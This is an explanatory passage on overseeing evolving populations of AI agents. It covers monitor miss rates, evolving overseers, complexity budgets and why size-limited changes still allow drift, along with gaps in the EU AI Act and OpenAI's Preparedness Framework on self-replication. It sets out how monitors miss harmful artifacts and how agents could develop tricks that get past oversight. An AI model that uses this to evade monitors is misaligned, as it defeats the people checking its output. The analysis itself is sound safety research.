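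Suppose a system makes 1,000 artifacts a day, of which ten are harmful, and people can review 100. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the harmful artifacts and 9 per cent of the harmless ones sends the reviewers about 98. They can keep up, but even if they never make a mistake, the monitor still misses one harmful artifact a day. An evolving overseer might learn to catch it. The overseer would need extra computing and would have to be checked, because if it improved only against the current agents, it could lose the ability to recognise older tricks.

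Their other main proposal is a complexity budget, which limits how much each new artifact can differ from the last. This gives reviewers time to understand what has changed, but slows discovery. POET does something similar when it rejects obstacle courses that are too hard, though Wang and colleagues chose that limit to help the robots learn.

A limit on the size of each change doesn't limit the total change. If a program may grow by 1 per cent at a time, it can double in size after 70 steps. Small changes can also have large effects. In Avida, the hardest logic operation usually appeared after a single mutation, so a limit on the number of code changes would have allowed it. Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe. This would prevent gradual drift, but it would rule out much of the novelty that makes open-ended systems attractive.

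Sheth and colleagues propose these ideas as research directions and say that none is a complete solution. Researchers have tested some parts, such as blocking unsafe actions in reinforcement learning. OpenART Arena probably comes closest to adaptive oversight in practice, but its evolving tests exposed many faults without correcting them.

### Law and laboratory policy

No law or laboratory policy appears to deal specifically with evolving populations of agents, though the evidence is thin. Rana and Singh say that many current frameworks focus on matters such as a model's abilities, its intended use, human oversight and monitoring after release. They cite the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think these measures are still necessary but would not identify when a single system becomes a population that can evolve.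 Their letter argues for a new assessment and does not survey the law.

The AI Act and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both address replication as something a model can do, but neither limits inheritance or selection across many copies. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, mention models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible systemic risk. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, listed autonomous replication and adaptation as a subject for research, without the thresholds it set for biological or cyber risks.

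Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems but don't define the term. An audit also needs someone who is responsible for the system. That party is easy to identify when one company breeds its own agents, but much harder when thousands of users have modified and shared them.
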